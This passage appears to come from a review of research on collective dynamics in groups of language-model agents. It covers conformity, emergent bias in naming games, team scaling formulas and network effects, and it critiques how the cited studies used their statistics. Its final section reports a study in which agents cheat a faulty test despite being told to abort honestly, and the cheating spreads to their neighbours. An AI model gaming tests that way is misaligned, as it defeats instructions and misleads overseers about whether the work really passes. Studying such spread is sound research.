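Dolan writes that early interactions can create a false majority. This can happen without manipulation, but it should be uncommon for β = 2 and h = 0.1. By a standard approximation, a group of 50 that starts evenly split would drift by chance past the 40–60 tipping point to the disfavored side in roughly one run in twelve. A stronger bias would make this rarer. Most of the trapped groups in the study started on the disfavored side or had fixed agents to push them there.

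The forced choice is another reason for caution. The prompt told agents to reply with only one of the two opinions, and the program discarded any other answer and left the agent's opinion unchanged. A model that would normally decline to take sides, or would describe both positions, could not do so. The researchers also switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Current models usually reason before they answer, and the study does not show whether that would increase h, β or both.

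De Marzo concedes part of this. He told Dolan that the earlier experiment with letters had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer" and called that a limitation. But he argued that the simplicity isolates conformity, and that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. This is a fair answer for a study of whether agents can agree, but a weaker one for a study of whether they agree on the wrong thing, because a goal could strengthen the preference for one option and so free a trapped group. The later paper presents the lack of memory as part of a finding, which is that the group retains its past although no agent remembers anything.

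Pressure from a majority can overcome a plain fact as well as a mild preference. Dolan describes another experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models made no mistakes when alone, but they began to choose the wrong line when told that a group of others had chosen it.

The missing exchange of arguments is harder to dismiss. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) gave two agents starting positions on one of 12 topics and let them argue for five rounds. Priesemann also co-wrote the study with 100 pairs. The agents typically moved toward a default opinion for the topic, mostly in the first round, and this built-in pull explained more of the changes than any other single factor in all six models. For GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's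 influence was at least as large as the pull, but these two models changed their opinions least. For most models, then, the pull (h) mattered more than the interaction, and groups do not get stuck under that condition. However, two agents have no majority to follow, so the experiment can't show how 49 opponents with arguments would affect an agent.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) also found that built-in tendencies decide the outcome. Agents from eight small models stated how probable a claim was, saw one other agent's estimate and revised their own. Their revisions often pushed the average in the same direction, and sometimes an agent moved away from its peer's estimate instead of toward it. In simulations based on these measurements, populations of four of the models became confident in false claims. Under a steady push, the starting opinions affect only how long the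 process takes, so there is no second state in which the group can get trapped. When 10 percent of the agents had fixed opinions, they shifted the average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which prevented agreement but did not reverse the outcome. Tipping therefore depends on agents seeing a whole majority at once and having to pick a side, so it is not a general property of language-model groups.

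The two-parameter equation may carry over to debates better than the trap does. Okawa changed the bias directly, by making one answer's token more likely, and found that even a weak bias led groups to near-unanimity at low sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures suppressed this effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues saw no such suppression, but they only tested temperatures up to 0.5, whereas Okawa tested up to 1.5.

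Okawa also fitted bias and conformity to groups of three identical models and used the values to predict how groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 would behave. The predictions closely matched the results, and the mixed groups reached a weaker consensus than the uniform ones. In a task about gender stereotypes, however, the fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative, meaning they leaned away from the majority, and a group of such agents has only one stable state. GPT models that follow the majority when they read a list may therefore not do so when someone asks them to update an answer.

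## How outcomes change as agents are added

In most experiments so far, each agent saw the whole group's opinions at once. Agents can also meet one partner at a time and remember how earlier meetings went. A group of such agents can settle on an option that its members did not prefer at the start, and its size can determine which option wins.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a population comes to share a word without anyone in charge. In its minimal form, each agent keeps a list of words for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one tells the other a word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first and then shrink until a single word remains.

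*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) had language models play a version of the game with points. Two agents each chose a letter at the same time, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, three of the four models agreed on one letter within 15 rounds (a round is as many meetings as there are agents). Groups of 200 also agreed.

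Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. This happened even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. To find the cause, the researchers cut the options to Q and M and recorded what a Llama 3.1 70B agent chose after each possible history. The agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first choice, which is consistent with no preference, and 56.3 percent of the time by its third.

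The bias came from how the agent reacted to failed meetings. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The two percentages would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. A model that is neutral when its memory is empty can therefore still be biased when its memory is mixed, and a test of its first choice will miss this.

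### A table in place of a formula

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) built a reduced model from these reactions in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Each agent chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings. A meeting has four possible results, because the agent and its partner can each choose either word. Including the shorter memories of agents that have had fewer than five meetings, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers recorded the language model's probability of choosing the first word. A simulated agent looks up its choice in this table, so even a run with 10,000 agents needs no further calls to the language model.

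The table describes single agents, so its forecasts for groups are a real test. A preprint with the same title, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), reports two checks. Simulated groups closely matched groups of live agents in all three combinations of model and word pair that the researchers tried. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and one word pair, the researchers also compared table entries with 1,000 sampled answers for each of 64 memories. Four entries differed significantly at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. The method was possible because agents had to give their choice before any reasons. For a model that reasons first, a researcher would have to sample many answers for every memory.

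In a very large group, all that matters is the fraction of agents that have each memory. If x_k is the fraction with memory k, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j \;-\; x_k$$

Here P_k(i,j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. A random pair has memories i and j with probability x_i x_j, so the sum is the total probability that an agent has memory k after a meeting. The term −x_k is there because each meeting replaces an agent's old memory with an updated one.

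The probabilities P_k(i,j) are calculated directly from the table, so nothing has to be fitted to the group's behavior. If agents with memories i and j choose word A with probabilities q_i and q_j, both choose A with probability q_i q_j, the first chooses A and the second B with probability q_i(1 − q_j), and so on. Each agent then adds the result to its memory, dropping the oldest meeting if the memory is full.

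At a fixed point, arrivals and departures balance:

$$\sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j = x_k$$

Full agreement on A is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only A always chooses A again, and the same holds for B.

A memory of one meeting is enough to show how interaction can create or reverse a preference, and the equation is then easy to solve by hand. Let a be the share of choices that are A. A fraction a² of agents remember a match on A, (1 − a)² remember a match on B, and 2a(1 − a) remember a mismatch. Suppose that agents always repeat a successful word and that, after a mismatch, they choose A with probability r on average. The share of A then changes at the rate

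$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2 + 2r\,a(1-a) - a = (2r-1)\,a(1-a)$$

If r is above one half, A grows from any starting share except zero. The preference agents had with an empty memory only sets the starting share. With r = 0.55 and first choices that favor B by 70 to 30, A passes 50 percent after about 8 units of time (each agent plays about once per unit) and 99 percent after about 54. Group size matters because in a small group, a few lucky early matches can establish B before this slow drift has much effect.

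### Bias that grows, appears or reverses

Flint and colleagues ran the simulation for Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using eleven word pairs chosen because they are sensitive to social bias. In groups of 24, Llama and GPT-4o both showed three patterns. For "American" and "Mexican", groups strengthened the preference that single agents already had. For "White" and "African", single agents were neutral, but groups favored "African". For "straight" and "gay", single agents leaned toward "straight", but groups more often agreed on "gay".

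The direction also depended on the model. Single agents from all four models had nearly the same attitude to "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

As groups grew, their outcomes became more predictable. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the researchers counted how often groups that reached agreement chose "African":

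| Agents in the group | Agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A mild tilt in a test of three agents would become a certainty in a test of a thousand. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". A small test can even show the wrong direction, since Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

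How groups reached agreement also depended on their size. Small groups often agreed within a few rounds on whichever word got ahead by luck. In medium-sized groups, the typical time to agreement grew with the logarithm of the group's size, and some runs took much longer. In very large groups, nearly every run took about the same time.

This is almost the opposite of what De Marzo and colleagues found, which was that agents could no longer agree once the group passed a critical size. Their agents read a list that grew with the group, whereas an agent in the naming game reads about its last five meetings regardless of group size.

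The minimal naming game provides a baseline with one parameter. An agent that has both words on its list picks the first with a fixed probability p, regardless of its history. The model correctly predicts that the favored word wins more often as the group grows and eventually wins every time. But it can only strengthen a preference that agents already have, not create or reverse one. Its predictions were closest to the results for Phi-4, and even there they were far off for five of the eleven word pairs.

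The bias h from the previous section would have the same problem if someone measured it from first choices, because a fixed preference cannot represent one that changes with memory. The table can represent such changes, but it needs 1,365 probabilities, which researchers have to measure again for every model and word pair.

### When agreement lasts

Agreement can be a fixed point without being stable, so Flint and colleagues calculated what happens when a few agents deviate. The agreement is stable if the deviation shrinks and unstable if it grows. In the one-meeting example, a small share of agents using A in a group that otherwise uses B grows at the rate 2r − 1, so agreement on B is unstable whenever r is above one half.

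With longer memories, a group can stably agree on either word. In the preprint's calculations, this is true of all eleven pairs for GPT-4o and Phi-4. The certain outcomes in large groups therefore assume that the agents start with empty memories. A large GPT-4o group that already uses the less favored word may well keep using it, like the trapped groups in the previous section.

A few combinations did not settle reliably. Large Llama groups often failed to agree on "less" or "more", because agreement on either word is unstable and the group drifts back to a mixture. Something similar happened with "old" and "young", where agreement on one word is unstable and agreement on the other is borderline. Small QwQ-32B groups also failed to settle on "husband" or "wife" in a few runs.

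Ashery and colleagues tested how stable an agreement was by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding agents that always chose the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that makes the rest switch. Experiments with people in similar games have put it at about 25 percent. Among the language models, it ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B, a majority. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, as expected if agreement on it was unstable. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the critical mass approaches a fixed value in large populations and that a mean-field model reproduces it.

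The naming game leaves out much of what agents do in practice. All the agents in a group came from the same model, and any two could meet. The preprint's sample prompt describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2", so an agent had no reason to think that its partners changed. An agent that knew it was meeting strangers might give less weight to its last failure, which would change the table. The effect of group size remained when agents could add short justifications to their choices, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also remain.

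### Whether more agents do better work

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* examined whether adding agents improves results the way adding neurons improves a neural network. Its method supported collaboration among more than a thousand agents, and irregular networks of agents did better than regular ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe the growth found in that study as logistic, meaning performance rises and then levels off. They also cite a survey that found no universal pattern.

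Their own study is a broader attempt at a formula. It covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organizing the work. There were nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, which included financial analysis, web research and software repair. The work went to one of five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents whose outputs a program merges
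- a centralized team with an orchestrator that assigns and checks work
- a decentralized team whose members debate
- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct exchanges

Teams typically had three agents, not counting any orchestrator. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and the same total token budget, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

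On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but results varied widely by task. Centralized teams scored 81 percent higher than single agents on financial analysis. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than single agents. A financial question splits naturally into parts, such as company filings and regulatory news. Crafting a wall requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item in that order, so extra agents only add messages. The researchers also gave each benchmark a complexity score, but the scores for financial analysis (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42) were nearly the same.

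Their formula is a linear regression with 20 parameters. It predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination, such as how many messages the agents exchange. In cross-validation, where the formula predicts configurations left out of the fit, it explained 37.3 percent of the variation in success. A four-parameter version using only capability, tools and number of agents explained 36.0 percent, so the other 16 parameters added almost nothing. The full formula also has the worst score of the four versions compared on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and on which lower is better. It scores −236.3, against −238.8 for the four-parameter version, although the paper calls it the best of the four on this criterion.

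The blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, with 180 configurations, four benchmarks and an explained variance of 51.3 percent. Explained variance fell to 37.3 percent after two more benchmarks were added, which suggests that part of the earlier fit was specific to the first four.

In the regression, the number of agents had no clear effect of its own, but the number of agents multiplied by a single agent's success rate had a negative coefficient. From this, Kim and colleagues derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. The rule is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less for a team to improve, and it held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the two added benchmarks. But the regression was also fitted to those results, and the statistical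 support is weaker than the paper suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent. Correcting for this raised the p-value of the multiplied term from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. Kim and colleagues say the correction confirms the rule, but they cite the coefficient for a single agent's success rate, which shows only that teams, too, do better on tasks that one agent does well.

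The formula was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting a score. It identified the best of the five arrangements in 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for a rule based on capability alone and 20 percent for random choice. These configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the formula, although Kim and Liu present the result as success on "unseen tasks". When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates poorly.

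They also tried the formula on three newer models, using the web research benchmark. All three had the same capability score, so the formula made the same predictions for each:

| Arrangement | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
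| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula's average error was under 8 percentage points, but it predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three models, and the hybrid was not the best choice for any of them. For GPT-5.2, the hybrid did worse than a single agent. When the arrangements differ by only a few points, an error of a few points is enough to make the formula rank the wrong one first.

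A formula for the cost of teamwork shows how averaging can flatter a fit. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns, T, grows with the number of agents, n, as

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

with an R² of 0.974. They fitted it to averages over the different arrangements. For three agents it gives about 24 turns, while independent teams of that size took 11 and decentralized teams took 26. For a single agent it gives 5.5, and the actual figure was 7.2. Someone planning a team would need to know how its members communicate as well as how many there are.

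Direct tests of team size suggest that the best number of agents is often small but depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer in decentralized teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent in building applications was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as agents were added, and using fewer tokens per agent does not necessarily produce better software.

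### Simulating the task instead

The contrast between financial analysis and PlanCraft suggests that a forecast should start from the dependencies between a task's steps. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) does this with a simulation. It represents a task as a directed acyclic graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. An agent can start a step only when all the steps it depends on are finished. In the standard arrangement, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of work. Chai measures a team either by the share of steps it finishes or by the best result it finds, since a team can do well on one and poorly on the other.

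Chai claims only that such a simulation can "roughly estimate" the best structure for a team "under suitable conditions". The conditions are fairly specific. The simulated tasks resemble a search by trial and error, where each step varies an earlier one and successful steps attract more variations. Later steps take up to ten times as long as the first and are less likely to help. About five in six variations improve on their parent near the start, and one in three do at the end. A job with a fixed list of parts, such as translating the chapters of a book, would have a very different graph.

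Chai fitted parts of the simulation to graphs from two real research runs, which are closer to a deployment than a benchmark is. One run was a search for a better way to train a language model, and the other was a similar search for an image generator. In the language-model search, the best result was at 94 percent of the graph's depth in both the real graph and the simulation. For the image generator, it was at 92 percent in the real graph and 88 percent in the simulation. This agreement is about the shape of the task, so it is not yet evidence that real agents would divide the work as the simulated ones do.

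However, the graph limits how much extra agents can speed up the work. In Chai's typical task, there are about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the time a step takes rises evenly from 1 unit in the first layer to 10 in the last. One chain through all the layers takes about 94 units, and adding agents cannot shorten it. All the steps together take roughly 3,000 units, so even a perfectly coordinated team could finish the graph only about 30 times as fast as one agent. This limit can be calculated before running any agents by dividing the estimated time for all of a job's steps by the estimated time for its longest chain.

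## Networks, lattices and unequal ties

In the naming games of the previous section, any two agents could meet. Agents on a social platform or in a company mostly deal with a few others, whose opinions may differ from those of the whole group. A single collective opinion m then no longer describes what an agent sees. Each agent i responds instead to a sum over its own contacts,

$$\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_j$$

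where s_j is agent j's choice (+1 or −1) and J_ij is the coupling from j to i, which is zero if the two are not connected. A group of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, far too many to fit one by one. A reduced model of a network therefore has to treat many ties as alike, and it can go wrong by treating the wrong ones as alike.

### Equal ties

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, varied only the network. Up to 100,000 simulated agents played the two-word game using lookup tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four language models. The networks ranged from one where any agent could meet any other to one where each agent had only four fixed neighbors. Two others mixed well-connected and poorly connected agents, and one of these had hubs with up to 100 neighbors in a population of 10,000.

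The same word usually won whatever the network. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of those 42 the same word won most runs on each network. The two combinations where the winner changed both came from GPT-4o. When 10,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet, they always settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had only four neighbors, they chose "he" in 95 percent of runs. This reversal became more reliable as the population grew, so chance in small groups can't explain it.

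Speed changed much more. With four neighbors per agent, QwQ-32B populations took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbors, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any word pair.

Sparse networks could also make agreement possible. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in fully connected runs but agreed in every run with four fixed neighbors. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbors before each meeting, keeping their number the same, agreement disappeared. Agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, which lets neighbors' memories become correlated. A mean-field model has no such correlations, so it can't predict this result even with a perfect table of individual behavior.

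An average also does not show which agents hold which positions in the network. On the network with hubs, the median critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3 percent when those agents occupied the hubs, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest neighbors.

### Friendly and unfriendly ties

Those ties varied in number but were all of the same kind. In *Physics of Agents*, El and colleagues made each tie between agents either friendly or unfriendly. The prompt told each agent that it tended to agree with its friendly contacts and disagree with its unfriendly ones. Each group had 32 agents, and each agent had three or four ties on average.

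Each group considered one question with two possible answers. For the 20 political statements, agents had personas, such as a liberal man in his thirties in the western United States. For the 40 mathematics problems, each agent had seen a different solved example. In every round, an agent read two-sentence messages from its contacts and answered without reasoning. Its opinion was the majority of five sampled answers. Each run had an initial vote followed by eight rounds. The 9,600 runs covered GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

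The reduced model starts from an energy, a number that is low when agents' opinions fit their ties and their own leanings:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}\,s_i s_j - \sum_i g_i s_i$$

J_ij is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie. A friendly pair lowers the energy by one if it agrees and raises it by one if it disagrees. For an unfriendly pair, the signs are reversed. The factor of one half corrects for the double sum counting every pair twice. In the last term, each agent has its own bias g_i, whereas all agents shared a single h in the two-parameter mean-field model.

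To get a rule for one agent, hold all the other opinions fixed. The part of the energy that depends on s_i is then −s_i f_i, where

$$f_i = \sum_j J_{ij}s_j + g_i$$

This is the noisy choice from the first section, with f_i in place of m. Dividing the top and bottom of that formula by the top gives

$$P(s_i = +1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta f_i}}$$

El and colleagues absorb the factor of 2 into the fitted numbers, and β into the bias as well, which gives the logistic rule

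$$P(s_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}s_j + g_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With a single β, an unfriendly contact pushes an agent away exactly as hard as a friendly contact pulls it closer. The researchers dropped that assumption in a version with three couplings:

$$P(s_i=+1) = \sigma\Big(\beta^+\sum_j J^+_{ij}s_j + \beta^-\sum_j J^-_{ij}s_j + \beta_0\sum_j |J_{ij}|s_j + g_i\Big)$$

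J⁺ contains only the friendly ties and J⁻ only the unfriendly ones, with their minus sign. The β₀ term is a pull toward any contact, friendly or unfriendly. A friendly contact thus has a total weight of β⁺ + β₀, and an unfriendly one a weight of β₀ − β⁻. El and colleagues note that two parameters would be enough to describe these two weights, but they keep the third so they can compare this version with the single-coupling one.

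### What one coupling missed

The table gives balanced accuracy on held-out questions, the score from the first section. For one round, copying the last opinion gets 50 percent on this score. The score also weights the two answers equally, so always predicting the same answer gets 50 percent too. The mean-field baseline ignores the ties and has each agent respond to the average of the whole group. For whole runs, the model gets only the first vote and has to predict all eight rounds.

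| Questions and model | One round: mean-field | One round: one coupling | One round: three couplings | Whole run: mean-field | Whole run: three couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political, GPT-4o mini | 57.9 | 77.6 | 86.0 | 56.0 | 76.2 |
| Political, Gemma 3n E4B | 68.2 | 62.3 | 75.4 | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Political, Qwen3.5 9B | 65.2 | 64.5 | 81.2 | 64.4 | 70.8 |
| Political, Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 53.9 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
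| Mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 65.4 | 70.1 | 86.2 | 55.2 | 68.2 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 3n E4B | 72.6 | 59.7 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 9B | 73.6 | 50.6 | 86.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

In six of the eight rows, the single-coupling model did worse than the mean-field baseline, although it included the network and the baseline did not. It did worse because it assumes that unfriendly contacts strongly push agents away, and so predicts many changes of mind that don't happen. In the three-coupling fits, the weight of a friendly contact ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, while that of an unfriendly contact never exceeded 0.73 and was clearly negative only once, for GPT-4o mini on political statements (−0.47). Agents mostly ignored the contacts they supposedly disagreed with, or even moved slightly toward them.

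Tests on new networks support this explanation. El and colleagues fitted rules to GPT-4o mini on random networks, then applied them to square and triangular lattices, where every tie is friendly. The single coupling did nearly as well there as the three couplings, with 92.7 percent against 94.7 percent for mathematics on the square lattice. On other new networks that included unfriendly ties, the gap was about 15 percentage points.

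The three-coupling rule transferred well to the new networks when predicting one round, scoring between 85.0 and 97.8 percent on all of them. Whole runs were harder to predict, with a lowest score of 59.7 percent for mathematics on triangular lattices, where the mean-field baseline scored 56.9 percent.

Including the network also helped least in predicting whole runs. For Gemma and Llama on mathematics, it improved on the mean-field baseline by less than two points in the table, and by 0.3 points or less on random networks not used in the fit. Errors accumulate over eight rounds because each prediction becomes the input to the next. By then these groups have often moved toward agreement, and when a group agrees, an agent's neighbors give much the same answers wherever it is in the network.

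The test with newer models had a similar result. El and colleagues built a group of 64 agents, half running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, and refitted the rule to it. When predicting one round, the three-coupling rule scored 81.9 percent on political statements and 80.0 percent on mathematics. They call it the best method, but the mean-field baseline scored higher for whole runs on mathematics, at 70.9 percent against 67.4. This test also used the same network for fitting and prediction. Because the rule was refitted, the result shows that its form suits newer models but doesn't show that the old fitted values carry over to them.

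In all these experiments, the agents updated at the same time. When GPT-4o mini agents updated at random times, a continuous-time version of the rule predicted their opinions over whole runs with a plain accuracy of 65 to 80 percent. That was only one or two percentage points better than predicting that no agent would ever change its opinion. Agents in real systems rarely update at the same time, so accuracy outside the laboratory may be closer to this.

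### More than three numbers

Each agent's bias g_i comes from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The researchers reduced each persona or solved example to three numbers and each question to another three. They then fitted 16 weights, one for each of these six numbers, one for each of the nine products between the two sets, and one for a constant. With the three couplings, this makes 19 fitted numbers for each language model and type of question.

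With these weights alone and no influence between agents, the model scored between 44.6 and 60.8 percent for one round, and was close to chance for three of the four language models. This is not surprising, since the researchers had only 20 mathematics problems or 10 political statements from which to learn how a question affects the bias. The three-coupling rule therefore succeeds mainly because of its couplings.

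A poor estimate of the bias can still distort the couplings. Majorities on mathematics problems moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. To explain this, El and colleagues fitted another version of the model with separate couplings for contacts that hold the correct answer. Correct friendly contacts pulled harder than wrong ones (2.29 against 1.98 for GPT-4o mini), and wrong unfriendly contacts pushed harder than correct ones. The researchers conclude that correct agents have more influence.

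However, the same pattern would appear if each agent leaned toward the correct answer on its own. The fitted bias can hardly represent such a leaning, because the correct answer was randomly A or B and the model includes only three numbers about the question. The movement toward the truth would then appear in the fit as influence from contacts who already held the correct answer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by swapping a contact's correct message for a wrong one and changing nothing else.

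The fitted rule also explains why groups rarely stayed undecided. The researchers divided the argument of σ by an adjustable temperature, which is separate from the language model's sampling temperature, and simulated the rule at 41 settings. The actual groups correspond to a temperature of 1, which is below the point where order breaks down. At that temperature, a few contacts who agree are enough to keep an agent from switching, so weak leanings grow into firm ones.

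### Why identical reruns set a limit

The model reproduces the mix of outcomes across groups much better than the outcome of any particular group, partly because repeated runs of the same set-up often end differently.

Suppose a set-up keeps its first majority in 60 percent of runs and reverses it in 40. Given only the set-up, the best forecast for a single run is that it will keep its majority, which is right 60 percent of the time. A model with a thousand more parameters can't do better, because the runs that reverse have exactly the same description as the runs that don't. Two reruns agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). But the forecast that 60 percent of such groups will keep their majority can be almost perfect, and the model does well at this kind of forecast.

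The limit is not quite this strict here, because the reruns also differed in their first votes. The model was given those votes, so it could in principle predict a group better than another run of the same set-up would. The researchers had also picked the questions on which agents gave the most varied answers. On questions where agents nearly always give the same answer, reruns would agree more often, and the rule that nobody changes their mind would be much harder to beat.

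### A critical exponent without a critical point

A stronger claim about a group would be that it belongs to the same universality class as the Ising model. The usual evidence is a critical exponent. For the Ising model on a square lattice, the susceptibility is roughly the number of spins times the variance of the collective opinion, and it peaks near the critical temperature. On an L-by-L lattice, the peak's height grows as L raised to the power 7/4, so doubling L makes the peak about 3.4 times as high. The peak grows with L because neighbors influence neighbors until patches of agreement span the lattice.

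In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Cristiano De Nobili repeated this measurement with language-model agents. Each agent saw whether each of its four neighbors was in the state "yes" or "no", then said which state it would like to be in. The lattices used to estimate the exponents ranged from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30, and the sampling temperature controlled the noise. De Nobili swapped the two labels throughout half of the runs to reduce the effect of a preference for one word.

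Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini had an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13, which matches the Ising value of exactly 1.75, but Llama 3.1 8B had 1.02 ± 0.05 and Mistral 7B had 2.01 ± 0.04. Someone who had tested only Phi-4-mini could easily have concluded that language models in general follow the Ising model of magnetism.

De Nobili checked the mechanism separately. For every update, he recorded the sum k of the four neighbors' states, which runs from −4 to +4, and the agent's new choice. He then fitted the logarithm of the odds of choosing +1 to a straight line:

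$$\log\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)} = 2(\tilde h + \tilde J k)$$

The slope gives the coupling and the intercept gives the bias, both already multiplied by β. If neighbors matter, the odds rise with k, but for Phi-4-mini they barely did. Its coupling was close to zero at every temperature, whereas the Ising model reaches its critical point at about 0.44. Its bias was 2.7 at low temperatures, enough to make an isolated agent choose its preferred label more than 99 percent of the time, and fell to almost nothing as the sampling temperature rose by about 0.2. The agents agreed at low temperatures because they all preferred the same label, and they stopped agreeing once noise hid that preference.

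De Nobili attributes the matching exponent to this steep fall, which produces a sharp peak, and to the narrow range of lattice sizes, but this explanation is incomplete. If agents are independent, the variance of the collective opinion is inversely proportional to the number of agents. The susceptibility is that variance multiplied by the number of agents, so the peak should have the same height on every lattice, however steep the fall, and the exponent should be 0.

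Pooling runs may explain the missing part. De Nobili combined runs with normal and swapped labels before calculating the variance. If the size of the majority differs between runs, that difference does not shrink on larger lattices, and multiplying it by the number of agents produces growth with an exponent of up to 2. For Mistral, the typical collective opinion had a magnitude of about 1.0 with one labeling and 0.5 with the other. Pooling these values alone would give a susceptibility of about 64 on a 35-by-35 lattice at the temperature of the peak, and De Nobili reports roughly 80.

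The two labelings were much closer to each other for Phi-4-mini. Even so, a spread between runs of about 0.14 in the size of the collective opinion would produce an exponent of 1.75 over the lattices De Nobili used. A steep fall in bias makes such a spread more likely, because small differences between runs then have large effects. De Nobili does not report the spread, so this explanation is a conjecture, but calculating the variance within each run would test it.

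The measured coupling is also specific to the experiment. The three models were small, and the question gave agents only the labels "yes" and "no" to consider. De Nobili mentions that other prompts changed the balance between bias and coupling dramatically. Bias dominated Llama 3.1 8B's answers on this lattice, but El and colleagues could predict its political opinions only by including the influence of its contacts. A low coupling for one prompt is therefore no evidence that a model is unaffected by its neighbors in general.

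### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Opinions and labels are harmless, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether cheating spreads along the ties of a network. The agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, got a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed. They were instructed not to use any trick to pass the test, and to abort and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

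Each of the 12 networks had 256 agents, and each agent could see the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

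This does not look like majority-following, because a group governed only by a majority force would have suppressed one cheater among six neighbors. A cheat also contains information about how to pass a test that every honest program fails, so one example can be enough for it to spread.

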